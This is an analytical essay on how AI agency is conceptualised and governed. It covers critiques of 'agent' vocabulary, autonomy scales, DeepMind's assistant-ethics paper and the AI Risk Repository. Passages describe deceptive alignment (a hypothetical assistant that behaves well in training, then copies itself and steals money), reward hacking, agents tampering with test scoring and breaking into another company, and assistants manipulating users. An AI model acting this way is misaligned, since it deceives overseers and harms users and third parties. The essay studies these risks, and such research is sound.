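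This evidence partly answers the caveat, because the agents did more than write about wanting access. But an incident can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because it doesn't compare models with different amounts of training, as Perez and colleagues did. It also doesn't show that the agents had a standing preference for power. The access was useful for tasks that people had set them, which is enough to make it an instrumental goal.

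### The case against the word "agent"

Critics had objected to this vocabulary well before 2023. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that shape an AI system. They proposed that "AI system" should always mean the software together with the people and institutions around it.

Their best argument is that a machine's parts limit what it can do. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its route but can be sure that it won't fly, because it has no parts for flying. They applied this reasoning to a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot, to keep playing, kills the person who tries to unplug it. The robot would need sensors that detect people, a limb or weapon, and software to control it, and somebody would have had to install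 all of these in a machine for playing chess.

Johnson and Verdicchio also rejected the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine has done. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. He thought no one could justly take the blame, because no one could have foreseen that the dog would learn this. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

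In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on the stochastic parrots paper applied this view to language models in a statement published through DAIR. They wrote that describing automated systems in human terms "misattributes agency" and that accountability belongs to the builders. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and the philosophy of language, calls agentic AI one of the most consequential myths in the field because it moves perceived responsibility from institutions to machines. The paper proposes "delegated human agency" as a replacement.

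The dispute gained practical consequences after the Hugging Face attack, when a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argued that talk of rogue agents can obstruct such investigations. Investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of the company's test design and its managers' decisions risk helping the company defend itself. Talk of rebellious machines also distracts from the company's own failure. Olson says that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

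Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, linked the words people use to describe AI systems to the remedies they seek. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that she was answering the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had said that agents were willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of unintended goals. Dignum argued that deception by a system is evidence about its developer's testing and safeguards. People who say that the model "wants" or "chooses" tend to look to technical alignment research for the solution, while those who start from the institution look to mandatory testing, incident reports and liability.

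The wording also helps to sell the product. Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, criticises journalists for borrowing the companies' humanlike language. As a comparison, she describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's wireless network by remembering that the password was a surname and room number. Nobody described the child as having escaped containment. She also cites the Associated Press's warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

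These critics can accept that the software did something nobody asked for. If the firm in version B reports that its agent went rogue, the report may describe the order of events accurately but leave out the person who gave the agent permission to delete the only copy.

### Agency without responsibility

Chan and colleagues accepted most of this criticism, including that talk of AI agency can mystify the technology and hide human labour, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that people who believe software can't have agency will fail to notice when they hand over their own. They also held that agency and responsibility are separate, because a principal can be responsible for what an agent does. They gave the example of a court holding an employer liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm.

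Chan and colleagues disagree with Johnson and Verdicchio less about the facts than it seems. Johnson and Verdicchio described AI research as the design of software that reaches a goal without a programmer fully specifying its course of action, which is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues meant by underspecification. They still concluded that such software's behaviour is "in the control of the humans that design them", because its program and hardware limit what it can do. They pointed out that Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, learned to post slurs but not to use online banking.

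Those limits are narrow for a vacuum cleaner, but a language model with a command line can do nearly anything the account's owner can do, and the people who trained the model may not know which accounts it will have access to. Someone can set the outer limits of a system's behaviour without knowing or choosing what it does within them. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people gave the storage agent its reach, but Chan and colleagues are right that this is not full control.

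The employer comparison is less secure. Negligent hiring concerns the employer's own carelessness, so a firm can defend itself by saying that it could not have foreseen what happened. "The agent did something unexpected" is the defence that Nguyen and colleagues fear. Many legal systems also hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful. Under that rule, it doesn't help the firm that the act was unexpected. Whether the idea of machine agency weakens accountability therefore depends partly on which rule a court applies.

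A dog may be a better comparison than an employee. It acts on its own and can surprise its owner, but people don't generally think this excuses the owner. In many places, an owner who knows that a dog bites has a heavier burden, so evidence of the dog's tendencies strengthens the case against the owner. Similarly, evidence that a model tends to work around restrictions can help show that its developer should have expected trouble. This is a reason to study the model's behaviour as well as the managers' decisions.

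Both comparisons usually involve one obvious principal, but version B has several. An employee typed the request, the firm supplied the credentials, one company may have written the scaffold, and another trained the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, treats the developer as a third party that ordinary agency relationships don't have. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in present agentic systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, particularly when agents trigger one another's actions. An agent may also have no employer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an agent that has no identifiable owner and trades shares from a bank account it controls.

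Separating agency from responsibility is therefore sound, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among these people or how calling software an agent affects an audience. Chan and colleagues cited a survey in which people who judged fictional AI robots mostly put moral responsibility on the developers. That is some reassurance, though the participants weren't reading a company's own account of a real accident. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the subject, by contrast describes calls to punish a "rogue" chatbot by deleting it, which would leave the people in charge unpunished.

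Dignum's claim about remedies fits poorly with Chan and colleagues, who used the vocabulary of agency and still recommended audits, limits on computing power, democratic control of AI development and a regulator that would approve algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. They also considered banning systems above a certain level of agency in sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice.

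The distinction between agents and chatbots can even help identify who is responsible. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reviews work on AI in government and argues that findings about accountability for chatbots don't carry over to agents. A person can review each answer a chatbot gives, but no one reviews each step an agent takes. An investigator who assumed that version B worked like version A would look for the administrator who approved the deletion and find nobody. It would be more useful to ask who set the permissions and who decided that the agent could delete files without asking.

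### Is more agency inevitable?

Techno-determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. Critics say the literature on advanced AI spreads this belief, which makes regulation seem pointless and excuses the developers. The DAIR statement described the race to build larger systems as a set of decisions driven by profit, not "a preordained path".

Chan and colleagues replied that a researcher can campaign to ban an agentic system while also studying how to reduce its harm if the campaign fails. They had also written that handing decisions to machines would result from collective human choices. Laws can change most of the pressures they listed, such as profit and weak regulation.

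"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" correctly forecast that companies would overcome the technical barriers or ignore them in the rush to deploy. A correct forecast doesn't show that nobody could have prevented the outcome. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development, which would make no sense if people couldn't control the pace, although The Indian Express notes some scepticism about the executives' reasons. Concern about agents doesn't have to make people passive either. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, took that year's reports as grounds for aggressive regulation.

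Chan and colleagues admitted that work on reducing harm can make a technology seem inevitable or encourage companies to deploy it, and answered that researchers should frame their work thoughtfully. That is good advice, but researchers can't control how others use their work. Nor can they hold a company's press office to their narrow definition of agency once it adopts the word.

### Control that people cede

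Margaret Mitchell signed the March 2023 statement, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Two years later, she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued against highly autonomous agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025). They argued that the risk to people grows as users cede more control to a system. Their case avoids much of the dispute over the word "agent".

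They cited Chan and colleagues on the need to anticipate harm from increasing agency, but doubted that software has agency at all. They noted that philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not known to have any. They therefore wrote about "autonomy" and "agentic levels". "Autonomy" is a slightly awkward choice, since Johnson and Verdicchio had considered it the most misleading word. But "ceding control" is something a person does, so the phrase keeps attention on the people responsible.

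Their scale has five levels. The last column applies it to the storage assistant.

| Level | What the model controls | A storage assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Displays advice about the bill |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program follows | Sends the request to the billing or the technical department |
| Tool call | Which tool to call and with what inputs | Requests a report on the largest folders |
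| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Lists files, runs a delete function, checks the new bill |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs its own clean-up program |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how raising an agent's level of autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety, equity and efficiency. Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying language model and exist at every level. As autonomy increases, efficiency can improve or get worse, while risks to privacy, safety and security grow. For example, an agent that can buy things from someone's bank account could also empty it.

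On safety, "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" cites instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, and the thought experiment about a machine that makes paper clips regardless of the consequences. Both come from the literature on advanced AI, which the 2023 statement had described as a distraction from real harm. The paper also covers job losses and biased data, and its lead author had signed that statement.

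Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should keep some human control in every system and should not build agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

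The evidence for a steady rise in risk is modest. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and reasoned from these about each value. This shows how ceding control could cause harm but doesn't measure how often it does. Their scale also combines what a system can do with what it has permission to do. A multi-step agent would have destroyed the firm's backups just as a fully autonomous one would, if its developers had written it a delete function. A fully autonomous agent working on a disposable copy of the account could not have destroyed anything important.

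The boundary they proposed has become hard to apply because software agents now routinely write and run code. Whether it rules out a given agent depends largely on how one reads the phrase "beyond limits set in advance", which could permit a coding agent in a sealed environment and forbid the same agent on the open internet.

### Measuring agency

Chan and colleagues wanted metrics for agency so that researchers could study when it causes harm. Others had already found ways to test planning and goal-directedness separately. The 2023 paper, however, has no rule for combining the four characteristics, and the choice of rule matters.

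Suppose a researcher rates each characteristic from 0 to 1, in the order of the first table. A factory robot gets 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the chat assistant in version A gets 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the ratings gives the robot 1.5 and the assistant 0.8, so the robot scores as much more agentic, although Chan and colleagues said it had no agency. Multiplying them gives the robot 0, which matches their view. But it also gives 0 to a system that plans brilliantly but always relies on a person to carry out its plans, even though such a system could have enormous influence.

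One way to measure directness of impact is to check whether a person approves each action, but Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed, all users of software agents, restricted agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so developers elsewhere may oversee agents differently.

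By this account, directness of impact depends on how carefully a particular person is working that day, so no test of the model alone could measure it. This is a problem for the suggestion to forbid systems above a threshold of agency in certain sectors. A regulator would have to rate each combination of software, permissions and staff, and rate it again when any of them changed. Even then, a threshold aimed at systems that plan for months would probably have allowed version B, which needed only two steps and a password.

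## "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

Chan and colleagues treated agency as something that many kinds of software have to some degree. In April 2024 Google DeepMind released *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length paper about one product that would have a good deal of agency, the personal assistant built on a language model. Different groups among its 57 authors wrote the 20 chapters.

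"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" has 57 authors, several of whom had worked on earlier harm lists. Iason Gabriel, Laura Weidinger and Zachary Kenton contributed to the 2021 taxonomy, and Renee Shelby to the 2022 review of sociotechnical harms. All but five of the 57 worked at Google, which was developing such assistants.

### A definition that includes action

The 2021 taxonomy had excluded risks that depend on what people build around a model. Gabriel and colleagues make action part of their definition of an AI assistant. They define it as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, as the user expects.

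An agent in this sense can perceive an environment and act on it towards a goal with some autonomy. A calculator also does a job for its user, but in a predetermined way. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table. The assistant asks what she likes to eat, checks her calendar, searches the web, offers some choices, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. The 2021 taxonomy had included nearly the same request, which its voice assistant, Jannine, agreed to carry out, but the only harm it discussed there was the stereotype in her reply.

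Gabriel and colleagues don't claim that an assistant has beliefs or desires. They leave open whether describing it as if it did would help people predict its behaviour, and whether human agency involves anything more than being predictable in this way.

The language interface matters because a user can ask for anything she can put into words, and the assistant can ask a question back. The word "function" refers to what the designers intend, so a system that fails to act as its user expects is still an assistant. For example, an assistant that sends an email its user would never have approved is a malfunctioning assistant. A definition that covered only systems that do act as their users expect would exclude it.

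Acting for a user implies what Gabriel and colleagues call bounded autonomy, meaning that the assistant plans within the user's goals and shouldn't set its own. The clause about domains in their definition covers both a narrow assistant that only handles correspondence and a general one that also teaches and plans a household's finances.

The last clause is the most demanding, because it covers the user's expectations as well as her instructions. An assistant should avoid actions that the user would think unlikely, and should check with her before taking one. In version B of the storage case, the agent followed its instruction, but it malfunctioned if the deletion would have surprised the employee. Whether she would have been surprised depends on how one describes the deletion. She might well have expected an assistant to delete old backups that nobody had opened for a year, but she would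 not have expected it to destroy the only copy of the customer records. Both descriptions fit the same command, and an assistant that did not know it was deleting the only copy would not stop to ask.

### Alignment with four parties

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues asked whose wishes a system should follow. In the chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reply that four parties are involved: the assistant, its user, its developer, and society, including people who don't use the assistant. They list the assistant because training may leave it with a goal that differs from everyone else's, though they assume it has no moral standing of its own.

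On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society and benefits nobody. The table illustrates this with invented examples of a woman using an assistant to look for a flat.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Training rewarded signed leases, so the assistant doesn't mention that a flat is damp |
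| Assistant | Society | It ends the search sooner by convincing her, falsely, that a district is dangerous, and she spreads the rumour |
| User | Society | It books every viewing of a flat for a week so that nobody else can see it |
| Developer | User | It recommends landlords who pay the developer a commission, although a cheaper flat suits her better |
| Developer | Society | The developer skips tests to launch early, and automated enquiries swamp small letting agencies |
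| Society | User | Under a national security rule, it reports every address she looks at to the police |
| Nobody | User | It misreads a date and gives notice on her present flat a month too soon |
| Nobody | Society | A fault makes it send one complaint to the city housing office thousands of times, and the office stops answering anyone |

Alignment researchers had mostly worried about the first row. The third, fourth and fifth rows are topics in fairness research. Under the older usage, an assistant that hoards viewings for its user is fully aligned with her, but "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" calls it misaligned. By the same reasoning, a face classifier can be misaligned even if its buyer is happy with it.

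Four parties make twelve pairs of winner and loser, but the list includes only six. Gabriel and Keeling consider the other six more morally ambiguous and discuss two of them. Strong privacy protections might favour users but ruin the developer's business, which would be a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one. And if a user ignores the goal an assistant is steering her towards, nobody with moral standing loses anything.

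*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* doesn't discuss an assistant that gains at its developer's expense. Some agents did this when they tried to interfere with the scoring in the OpenAI test that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in fits the second row, since it harmed an outside company.

Much depends on the word "disproportionately". Any assistant that books a viewing takes a slot somebody else could have had, so the question is how many it may take. Gabriel and Keeling doubt that weighing one person's interests against another's can settle such questions. Some interests, such as privacy, are rights that others' convenience shouldn't override. For the rest, they look to principles that a society would endorse after fair deliberation, and they mention experiments in which representative groups, or the communities most affected, help write the rules for a model.

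This answer is attractive because neither philosophers nor companies get the last word. But few societies have deliberated about flat-hunting software, and until they do, somebody has to choose. Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that developers now make many of these choices privately, which means developers are weighing their own interests against those of the other three parties. Gabriel and Keeling also expect commercial pressure to push developers to build assistants that people like but that do them little good, to lock users in, and to neglect non-users when the harm to each is small.

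The four-party account also improves on the best-known rival standard, Askell and colleagues' 2021 proposal that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling say that this standard has worked well for chatbots, but it gives little guidance when helping one person harms another. If two people want the same flat, an assistant can't help one without setting back the other, and that setback may not look like a harm within the conversation.

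### Accidents and wrong goals

The safety chapter, which Kenton wrote with Victoria Krakovna and three others, focuses on accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend. When an assistant can act for its user, an accident can cause harm directly. Some accidents happen because an assistant lacks a skill. For instance, it may treat all users alike when one of them has unusual needs. An assistant in wide use will also encounter situations that its training did not cover, and no fallback is safe in every situation. Ending a conversation is usually harmless, for example, but may not be if the user is in distress.

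Other accidents happen because a capable assistant pursues the wrong goal. Gabriel and colleagues imagine an assistant that predicts the results of many possible plans, scores each with some metric *M*, and carries out the plan with the highest score. This becomes dangerous if *M* is both misaligned, meaning that it ranks outcomes very differently from the way people would, and resource-unbounded, meaning that the assistant could always score much higher with much more money, power or energy. Plans that serve instrumental goals, such as gathering resources or disabling an off-switch, will then tend to score well.

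The storage agent meets only the first condition. If *M* is the monthly saving, it can't exceed the whole bill, so extra money or power would soon stop raising the score. The firm still lost its records. An agent told to maximise a company's profit could meet both conditions. The first condition is enough for an ordinary accident, but the catastrophic scenarios in the alignment literature also need the second.

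Gabriel and colleagues trace wrong goals to two causes that alignment researchers had already identified. One is reward hacking, which they call specification gaming and illustrate with the boat race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the right one only during training. Their real example involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Researchers showed it ten conversations in which an assistant asked the user for two unknown values before adding them up. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?"

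In a hypothetical version with higher stakes, an assistant has learned that its user likes to hold meetings in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, she would rather stay at home, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants and persuades her to go by lying about how well a vaccine works. The harm depends on both the assistant's actions and the user's belief in what it tells her.

The chapter also covers deceptive alignment, a problem the early taxonomies hadn't mentioned. A system in training receives a reward *R* but acquires a different goal, *G*. It also learns about its own situation, including that its developers will alter it if it scores badly on *R*. The best way to achieve *G* in the long run is then to score well on *R* during training and pursue *G* after release. In the chapter's hypothetical example, *G* is for people to click "accept" on the assistant's computer code. Once the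 assistant is free to act, it copies itself to other machines and steals billions of dollars to bribe people to click.

Ordinary tests can't detect deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned system behaves the same as an aligned one until release. The chapter therefore recommends research on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computation.

Gabriel and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment, because existing systems couldn't deceive the people overseeing them. In the same chapter, they cite GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker as real deception. Both can be true if strangers are easier to fool than developers. That is plausible but not very reassuring. By 2026, testers had benchmarks for agents that pursue a goal covertly.

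### Harm through reliance

In the chapter on influence, harm usually comes from what users themselves do after trusting the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. In a typical case of manipulation, an assistant bypasses a person's judgement without their noticing, to the benefit of the system, its designers or a third party. The 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues required a benefit to the agent itself. Including the designers extends the account to cases where the company profits.

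The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants describes a fitness assistant that a developer has trained to maximise engagement. The assistant doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise, plays on the user's worries about her body, and keeps her training until she injures herself. It needs no tools to do this. As an example of exploitation, the paper describes an online casino whose software picks out likely gambling addicts and offers them a free bet when their cursor movements suggest that they're about to leave. The software's objective isn't faulty, since it does what the casino wants.

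These harms had appeared in 2021 under manipulation. With an assistant, the relationship lasts longer and the system has more information about the user. Gabriel and colleagues suggest limiting memory and personalisation, and avoiding phrases such as "I feel", but concede that an assistant with less memory is less useful.

The chapter on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, also concerns reliance. Designers add some human-like features on purpose, such as a name, a voice or an icon that shows the assistant "typing". Others come from the training text. In one analysis of common data sources, a fifth of the dialogues contained statements that would sound human-like if a machine repeated them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

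People who trust an assistant or grow attached to it may tell it secrets or let it make their decisions. Some users of companion chatbots have come to feel responsible for the software's well-being, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that these users may neglect their own lives to meet needs that aren't real.

Studies of voice assistants suggest that fluent, human-like speech makes people think an assistant is more intelligent, and that people are more likely to delegate tasks to an assistant they think is intelligent. In 2021 the danger of overreliance was that someone would believe a wrong answer. When an assistant can act, trust also affects which passwords people give it. A firm might give an agent the credentials in version B partly because its replies are sensible. The evidence from these studies is indirect because it comes from products like Alexa, which seldom had access to anything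 critical to a firm.

### Many assistants at once

The cooperation chapter, by Edward Hughes, Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Gabriel, describes harms that can occur even when every assistant works properly. In one example, Rita and Robert want to have dinner together and leave the booking to their assistants. She prefers Japanese food and he prefers Italian.

In an invented example, Rita and Robert each get 3 points for eating together at their own favourite restaurant, 2 for eating together at the other's favourite, and 0 for eating apart. If Rita's assistant immediately books her favourite, a Japanese restaurant, and won't reconsider, Robert goes along because he would otherwise get 0 instead of 2. This serves Rita well, so developers who want satisfied customers have a reason to make their assistants faster and less flexible. But if both assistants commit to their own user's favourite at the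 same moment, Rita and Robert each get 0.

Gabriel and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Robert may also come to trust Rita less, without either realising that the software is the cause. Gabriel and colleagues think this matters little for a dinner but could matter a great deal if two elected officials let their assistants divide public money between schools and social care.

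The flat search shows the same problem with more people. Suppose twelve people each want to see one flat, and the agency offers twelve viewings. If every assistant books three to give its user a choice, the first four users take them all and the other eight get none. A developer who tested any one of these assistants with its own user would find nothing wrong.

A law can solve some problems of this kind, because developers can build it into the assistant as a constraint. Gabriel and colleagues add that a regulator or an agreement with penalties would have to bind all developers, since otherwise one could gain by ignoring the rule. Assistants could also make cooperation easier than it is between people, because they can make verifiable promises and search through far more possible deals than human negotiators could.

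The harm from unequal access also depends on interaction. In the 2021 taxonomy, people without access only missed the benefits, but in the 2024 paper they can also lose ground because other people have assistants. If assistants can easily arrange meetings with one another, their users will find it more convenient to meet other users and may come to favour them. People can be disadvantaged this way without relying on an assistant or ever using one. The telephone also gave its owners an advantage, but only in communication, whereas an assistant could help its user with job applications, rent negotiations and shopping.

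Gabriel and colleagues are fairly hopeful that the benefits of AI assistants will be widely shared. They point to evidence that less skilled workers gain the most from AI tools, and they note that assistants require little technical knowledge and that billionaires use the same search engines as everyone else. The comparison with search engines may be too optimistic, because an assistant that works on a task for hours uses much more computing than a search does, and a richer user can pay for more of it.

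### How far it joins the two traditions

The four-party account is the strongest link. Under it, a boat that circles for points and a casino that preys on addicts are failures of the same kind of relationship, and a product is not aligned merely because its owner is content.

Several fairness themes also change for systems that act. Besides unequal access, privacy is the clearest example. In 2021 the main danger was that a model would reveal personal data from its training text. An assistant also has to decide what to tell other people and assistants while it works for its user. Gabriel and colleagues point out that giving someone's name and contact details to the emergency services may seem harmless to most people, but not to someone from a marginalised group who has had bad experiences with the authorities.

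The paper adopts the concepts of reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, instrumental goals and deceptive alignment from alignment research almost unchanged. In a brief discussion of existential risk, Gabriel and colleagues say that scientists have reached no consensus on it, and they reject the argument that worrying about it must take attention from present harms. They cite training on human feedback, which researchers developed with long-term misalignment in mind and which now reduces harmful output in chatbots. This is a good example of a shared method, but it doesn't show that researchers working on existential risk and those working on present harms aren't competing for the same money and staff.

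Discrimination is covered less fully. The alignment chapter cites biased algorithms in courts, policing, health care and hiring as cases of misalignment, and an unfair system is one of its examples for the last row of the table. But none of the 20 chapters is mainly about discrimination by an assistant that takes actions, such as a landlord's assistant that reads applications for a flat and rejects people because of their names.

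The paper's advice to readers also reflects the old division. Gabriel and colleagues recommend the chapters on alignment, safety, malicious use and evaluation to people interested in technical AI safety. They recommend the chapter on access only to people interested in governance and public policy, so readers who follow the safety recommendations could miss the discussion of people who lack access to assistants.

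*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also described its method as speculative, because it dealt with products that often didn't exist yet. It acknowledged that a paper written mainly by experts would have blind spots, which research with the public could reduce.

### Profiles and institutions

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another co-author of the 2021 taxonomy, and Gabriel proposed a general way to describe agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They rate an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Each rating has several levels. Generality, for instance, runs from agents that specialise in one task to agents that can move between domains. They consider goal complexity critical for governance because, together with generality, it helps determine whether an agent could take over human work.

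These ratings only partly match the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues used. Efficacy is close to directness of impact, but it concerns how large an effect the system can have rather than whether a person stands between the system and the effect. Goal complexity overlaps with long-term planning, and autonomy with underspecification. Generality has no counterpart in the 2023 list, but it matters for rules that apply to one sector, such as a ban on highly agentic systems in finance, because a general agent can do financial work even if no one sold it for that purpose.

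On a rough judgement, the storage agent in version B has high autonomy, since nobody approves its steps, and high efficacy within the firm's account. Its goal is simple, with two linked steps. Its generality depends on whether one rates the underlying model, which could do many jobs, or the single job the firm gave it. Reporting the ratings separately as a profile avoids having to choose between adding and multiplying them, which had produced odd results for the factory robot.

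Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), a group that included Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves, criticize the approach more directly in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They warn that "sociotechnical alignment", the broad family that includes the four-party account, could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. They also argue that aligning individual systems with users or operators isn't enough, because the institutions around a system can be misaligned as well.

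In one example, a social media user wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as daily active users, advertisers as impressions, and investors as quarterly revenue. Each measure captures less of what she wanted than the one before. Under the four-party account, the result is a gain for the developer at the user's expense, which is correct but omits the advertisers and investors.

Edelman and colleagues propose that both AI systems and institutions use richer representations of what people value. A list of preferences doesn't show whether someone endorses a habit or wants to break it, and a written principle such as "be fair" is too open to interpretation. If a user asks for help with her health, an assistant with a richer representation might learn that she wants energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still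 mostly theoretical. Someone must also decide which wishes count as values, which again raises the question left open by the word "disproportionately".

Practical tools have used the 2024 paper more selectively. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites it and the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues as influences on its list of seven agent types. The framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, system reach and reversibility, and sorts it into a low, medium or high risk tier.

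A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier. This rule would have caught the storage agent. If its deletions are irreversible and it scores 1 on everything else, its average is 14/12, or about 1.2, which looks safe. Under the rules as written, the average never affects the tier. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and a single 2 makes it medium, so the highest score and a separate autonomy rating always determine the tier.

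None of the twelve dimensions concerns who gets hurt. The blast radius dimension rises with the number of people affected, but it doesn't distinguish a harm spread evenly from one that falls on a single group. Liu and colleagues include a checkbox for agents that make credit decisions, where discrimination is a familiar danger, but ticking it changes the tool's recommended controls without affecting the risk tier.

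## How agents entered general classifications of AI risk

By 2024, researchers, companies and governments had published dozens of overlapping lists of AI risks. A group based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland began to collect them in a public database. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To build the database's categories, the group started with the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy and changed it whenever risks didn't fit. Their notes on these changes show fairly exactly what the 2022 taxonomy lacked.

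### Risks that did not fit

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to place every item in an existing classification, look for themes among the items that don't fit, revise the categories, and repeat until everything relevant has a place. They chose the 2022 taxonomy because it covered many kinds of risk and because it and its companion papers were among the most cited they had found.

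One member of the group tried to sort 100 risks into the original six domains. Those that did not fit mostly concerned failures of the AI system itself, attacks on AI systems, and the conditions under which companies build them, such as weak regulation and races between developers. The group therefore added a seventh domain. Its first entry was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The others covered unreliable systems, opaque systems, the possible rights of sentient AI, and lethal autonomous weapons. The group put its entry on people who delegate essential decisions to AI in one of the original domains, human-computer interaction.

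After another 100 risks, they reworded several entries to include decisions and actions "beyond generating textual content in response to prompts", because some documents dealt with AI other than language models. For agents, the rewording may matter as much as the new domain. The 2022 entries on discrimination and privacy described harm done by text, while the reworded ones can also cover a system that rejects a loan application or sends a file to the wrong person.

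The last round of revisions to the repository separated what a system does from what it is able to do, much as Shevlane and colleagues had separated alignment tests from capability tests. Autonomous weapons lost their own entry during the revisions and now appear as an example under malicious use. Armies want such weapons partly because they act alone, but the repository classifies them by the intentions of the people who deploy them.

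The published version adds a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risk, to the 23 in the notes. This risk arises when AI systems interact, and it may occur even if each system is safe by itself. In one example, some driving models were trained on American conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles and others on Indian conventions. Together they blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path.

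### How many frameworks cover systems that act

For each subdomain, the table gives the share of documents that mention it and the cause the coders attributed to its risks.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Cause: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 18% | 66% | 16% |
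| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% | 8% | 74% | 18% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 6% | 66% | 28% |

Half of all frameworks mention AI that pursues conflicting goals, but the gap left in 2022 may not have closed. The longer description of that subdomain begins with the possibility that AI could rival or surpass human intelligence, and the documents coded there include work from 2016 and 2018 about hypothetical advanced systems. The DeepMind researchers had already referred their readers to this literature. The figure doesn't show that half the frameworks cover an ordinary model that has been given a password.

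The 7 percent for multi-agent risk represents five documents, all from 2024 or 2025, and is probably a little low. Gabriel and colleagues devoted a chapter to assistants that fail to cooperate, but the coders did not mark their paper under multi-agent risk, perhaps because they reached it before the subdomain existed. The 74 documents also do not include the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues on agentic systems. Slattery and colleagues themselves note that most frameworks focus on language models rather than agents.

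The coding also shows how DeepMind's own lists changed. The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains, none of them in the new seventh domain. The coders marked Weidinger's 2023 revision, which mentions circumventing human control, under conflicting goals. Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 paper covers 16 subdomains, including conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and loss of human agency, but the coders found nothing in it to place under unfair discrimination or unequal performance across groups.

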